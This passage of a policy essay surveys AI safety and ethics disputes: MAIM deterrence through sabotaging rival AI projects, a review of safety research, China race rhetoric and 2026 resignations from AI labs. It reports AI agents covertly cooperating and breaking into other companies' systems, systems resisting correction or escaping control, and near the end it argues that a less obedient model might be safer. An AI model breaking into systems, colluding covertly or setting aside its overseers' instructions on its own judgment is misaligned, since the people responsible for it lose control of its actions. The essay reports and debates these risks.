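Appeals to rivalry with China can also be used against regulation. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a May 2026 article in the AI news outlet Transformer, traces how companies have used that rivalry to seek defence contracts and weaker regulation. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If cutting a testing office helps China by weakening American AI, a lobbyist can argue that any rule that slows an American lab does too.

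In February 2025, though, the likely alternative was no institute, which would not have restored any work on bias. The security argument was defensible as an emergency measure, but it is harder to defend as a permanent account of what government testing is for.

### Security as the right frame

Some safety researchers would use the security argument even with a friendly audience. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the best way to deal with AI is to view it "through a national security lens". Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the national commission on AI that reported in 2021. Alexandr Wang at the time ran Scale AI, a data company with Pentagon contracts.

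They compare AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology, which can also strengthen a country or kill large numbers of people, and reject the usual comparison with electricity or the printing press. They discuss threats from rival states, terrorists and AI systems that escape human control, but not discrimination. They treat loss of control, the oldest worry in AI safety, as a national security problem like the other two.

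Their best-known idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, named after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Suppose one country starts a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. It might lose control of the system, which would endanger everybody, or it might keep control, in which case it could dominate a rival country. Both outcomes threaten the rival's survival, so the rival's leaders have good reason to sabotage the project. They could secretly corrupt the training of the model or, at the extreme, bomb the data centre. The first country's leaders can foresee this, which gives them reason not to start.

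Hendrycks and his co-authors think AI powers are already close to this position and need to keep it stable. They say governments should tell each other in advance how they would respond to particular actions, put data centres far from cities, and allow rivals some view of what happens inside them.

The strategy has two other parts. To keep dangerous AI from terrorists, governments would track advanced chips much as they track uranium and help protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Companies would have incentives to detect and block malicious use. To stay competitive, countries would make their own chips and adopt AI in their armed forces. Hendrycks and colleagues call AI-enabled weapons and the careful use of AI in military command "increasingly essential" to military strength.

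*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a paper Hendrycks led, had instead emphasized that the race between nations and companies was itself dangerous, because each competitor might gain for a while but humanity would end up worse off. Hendrycks and his coauthors hoped that extremely dangerous systems would either not exist or belong to a democratically accountable body that used them for everyone's good. The 2025 strategy still opposes a rush to superintelligence, but relies on the threat of sabotage to prevent it.

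That makes it a poor match for the argument Abiri calls the Regulation Sacrifice, in which a country must drop its rules to win. Under MAIM, a country that tries too hard to win gets attacked. Khlaaf and Myers West's objection, that fear of losing an arms race makes almost any accident seem acceptable, applies better to the strategy's advice about military AI. An army that thinks AI weapons are essential has a reason to field them before engineers can show that they work. Hendrycks and his co-authors do list keeping "meaningful human control" over AI-assisted command as a hard problem, and they don't claim that technical fixes will solve it.

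MAIM depends on a questionable comparison with nuclear deterrence. Satellites can usually detect a missile launch, but a training run looks much like any other work in a data centre, so a government could attack a harmless project by mistake or notice a dangerous one too late. The paper's historical examples also give grounds for doubt. Hendrycks and his co-authors recall that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Nobody carried out either attack, and both countries built nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and his co-authors could answer that AI projects are easier to sabotage than nuclear ones, a central claim of their paper, but leaders might still hold back, as they did then.

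Civil-liberties advocates have a different reason to worry, because intelligence agencies and company security staff would carry out much of the strategy. It involves spying on rival AI projects, using chips that report their location, checking customers' identities and guarding against untrustworthy employees. The paper lists the need to "prevent ideological leaks" among the hard problems. The phrase could refer to an employee who passes a model to a foreign government, or who publishes it out of a belief in open software. A company could use the same safeguards against an employee who warns the public that the model is dangerous.

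Two of the three authors, Wang and Schmidt, also had a stake in some of the advice. Transformer reports that Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. The day after President Trump's 2025 inauguration, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling him that America must win "the AI War". Schmidt's commission had called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI. This doesn't make the reasoning about sabotage wrong, but it is a reason to scrutinize the purchasing advice.

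Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) responds to such dangers more cautiously. It accepts a warning from Anthropic, but argues that nobody should use it as a pretext for entrenching American labs or escalating the rivalry with China.

### Looking for common ground

Other researchers think the dispute rests on too narrow an idea of AI safety. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that tying the field to human extinction excludes people who work on safety for other reasons, misleads the public about what the field does, and turns people who doubt the forecasts of extinction against safety measures in general.

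They tested this idea by reviewing published safety research. On November 1, 2023, they searched two large databases, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They then followed citations from 11 influential papers to find papers the searches had missed. The searches produced 2,666 papers and the citations another 117. After reading titles and abstracts, and then full texts, they kept 383, or about one in seven.

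They sorted these papers by the kind of risk each addressed. The table lists the risks from most to least studied, with typical examples.

| Risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | A model fails on blurred or unusual inputs |
| Lack of monitoring | Nobody can tell why a model made a decision, or it violates someone's privacy |
| System misspecification | Designers misunderstand what the system needs to do |
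| Lack of control enforcement | A system pursues goals that differ from people's preferences |
| Unsafe exploration | A robot tries harmful actions while it is learning |
| Adversarial attacks | Someone alters an input or poisons the training data |
| Non-stationary distributions | Conditions change after training |
| Undesirable behaviour | A system cheats to get its reward or resists correction |

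The few papers that discuss existential risk directly are in the last group. Most of the others would look familiar to an engineer who works on aircraft or power stations. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety grew out of ordinary technological safety and should be presented that way. Khlaaf and Myers West take a similar position.

The review's method made a broad result likely. A search for "robust" picks up much work on statistical reliability by people who may never have called themselves AI safety researchers, though Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh kept a paper only if it stated a clear need for safe AI. They also left out most preprints, research self-published by labs, and discussions on forums such as LessWrong. Much of the writing about extinction appears in those sources. They acknowledge these gaps and advise caution. Their search also ended the day before Rishi Sunak launched AISI,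 so the review describes the field before the security turn.

An AI ethics researcher could also point out that discrimination is not one of the eight categories. The review mentions bias as a concern, but it excluded papers whose findings applied only to "a very particular application domain". That rule would have removed many studies of hiring or lending software. Engineers and ethics researchers both insist that a system can be judged only in the setting where people use it, so the review may have left out some of the best evidence for common ground.

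Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, told The Obsolete Newsletter that having to pick between ethics and safety was a false choice. He worked on AI ethics for years before he became known for warning about extinction, and he led the International AI Safety Report, which covers both ethics and safety.

AI safety researchers and their critics agree more readily on procedures than on which danger comes first. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 and was about to join METR, the evaluation group that had studied the Hugging Face break-in. *Joe Benton Quits Anthropic Safety Team* (Mehta, 2026) reports that he called for more transparency, incident reporting, minimum safety standards and independent evaluations. Khlaaf also wanted evaluators independent of industry, but for a different purpose. Secrecy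 also bothers both groups. In August, a few days after Protect Democracy requested the White House's testing framework, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) covered the decision to withhold it as one of the two main items in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*.

Calls to protect whistleblowers have brought ethics and safety concerns together before. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, endorsed by Bengio, asking companies not to punish staff who speak out about risks. They warned of dangers ranging from deeper inequality and misinformation to human extinction.

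A measure that both groups support can still leave out one group's concerns because of how it defines its terms. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents and protects some employees who speak up. But it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Those provisions would not help an employee who discovered that a model gave poorer teenagers worse career advice. A fairly simple remedy is to include both bias and dangerous biological capabilities in auditors' instructions, since an auditor with access to a model can test for both in the same week.

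### Rejecting the race with China

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence who studies the risks of frontier AI, agrees with the critics about the arms race. He and Stephen Cave wrote a 2018 paper on the dangers of race rhetoric, and *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* cites it.

In an essay for The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argue that China "does not appear to be racing" towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. They write that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent, and that the country's leaders had not made AGI a national priority. The government wanted factories and firms to adopt AI so that the economy would depend less on cheap exports. They saw no Chinese equivalent of the Manhattan Project. They conclude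 that the real race is between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation.

They also think the story has led the United States to miss a chance to cooperate with China. In February 2025, Chinese scientists and policy specialists launched a counterpart to the Western safety institutes and proposed joint work on AI's dangers. The international network of institutes had excluded Chinese institutions.

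Transformer's article, whose author was preparing a paper on the subject with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, links the story of an AI race with China to military work. Defence companies used fear of China to argue for a larger military role for AI, and the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

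The article also criticizes parts of the safety world. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded CSET and RAND, two research organizations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about AGI and China. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued for an alliance of democracies that would develop AI quickly while denying chips to their rivals. Critics who blame both AI safety and the labs for the arms race therefore have some evidence. Transformer discloses that the same foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is its main funder, which suggests that the foundation funds people on both sides of this dispute.

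The evidence that China isn't racing has limits. The Wire China essay describes policy in 2025. In March 2026, China said in its new five-year plan that it would explore ways of developing general AI, though Transformer considers the wording cautious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, though they have far less money than their American rivals. A government can also want AI for drones and submarines without believing in AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that competition will continue. Their argument therefore weakens the case for hurrying towards AGI more than the case for military AI.

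Doubts about whether "arms race" is the right description of AI competition have spread beyond AI safety and AI ethics. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an essay collection from the Bennett School at Cambridge, includes writers from civil rights, diplomacy and national security who share these doubts.

### The 2026 breaks with the labs

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry. BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that he accused both companies of endangering people in a race to build models that can improve themselves. In this process, known as recursive self-improvement, models would design better models, and progress might become too fast for anyone to control. Staff had left labs with similar warnings before. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with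 our lives'* (2026) reports that this time important people still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that companies may be racing towards catastrophe.

Coxon's resignation prompted Benton to explain his own. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too serious. He thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's at Hugging Face partly through luck.

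In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published on October 8, Bengio (2026) asks the staff who remain at these companies to consider whether they want to be part of an effort that "may be pushing humanity towards the brink". He admits that staying has advantages, because employees have more information and resources than the public. But he thinks the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their aim of releasing the next model.

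Bengio also rejects the argument that America must reach self-improving AI before China, and each company's belief that only it would use the technology morally. He thinks neither country nor any company is prepared to build it safely. He compares the situation to 1946, when the United States offered to put the atomic bomb under international control and the plan failed within a year. His alternative is LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build AI that won't scheme against people. Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to its work.

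The Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on November 18, the day before Anthropic began a public share sale that raised over $81 billion. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could "concentrate power and escape human control". It also accuses the company of using its safety reputation to attract investors and staff, weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for rules that suit it. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

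The signatories come from groups that have often attacked each other. Hendrycks signed, and so did Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organizations concerned with AI and extinction. Rumman Chowdhury, a prominent AI ethics researcher, and Émile Torres, a philosopher known for attacking the ideas behind much of AI safety, signed too. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, quotes Hendrycks saying that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

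Neither the statement nor the three charges that Constantin lists from the Center for AI Safety's announcement mention the Pentagon, weapons or surveillance. The charges concern Anthropic's pitch to investors about self-improvement, its decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause, and its lobbying against safety bills. Some signatories may well object to Claude's use in war, but they could sign without saying so.

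These breaks support the critics on some points but not others. Many AI ethics researchers would agree that companies use the word "safety" to sell products and gain power, and that nobody should rely on the companies' promises. Bengio also shares the critics' view of the race with China. But the resignations are weak evidence of a protest against military work. Anthropic had been supplying intelligence and defence agencies since 2024, but the resignations came after AI agents broke into other companies' systems.

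The two groups even disagree about those break-ins. Khlaaf blamed bad engineering for the one at Hugging Face. If that is right, better engineering and outside inspection would deal with most of the problem. Benton and Bengio see the 2026 incidents as early signs that people are losing control of AI. In that case, labs would also need to slow down, because a more capable system might get out of a well-built test.

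### Labour and surveillance

These answers offer little on labour and surveillance. *Superintelligence Strategy* discusses automation, but as a disruption that governments must manage to preserve political stability. That approach could lead to help for people who lose their jobs, but it does not address software that sets the pace of warehouse work, or the pay of the Kenyan workers who labelled violent text for OpenAI.

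Hendrycks and colleagues take surveillance more seriously, warning that AI could make a totalitarian regime unshakable. But they are describing a state with a monopoly on superintelligence, while American civil-liberties groups are worried about agencies that already buy location data and can use today's models to analyze it.

Alignment research doesn't address this problem. If an agency wants profiles of people who attended a protest, a model that follows instructions perfectly will write them, and a less obedient model might be safer for the protesters. Limits on this use have to come from a law or a supplier's terms, as when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans.
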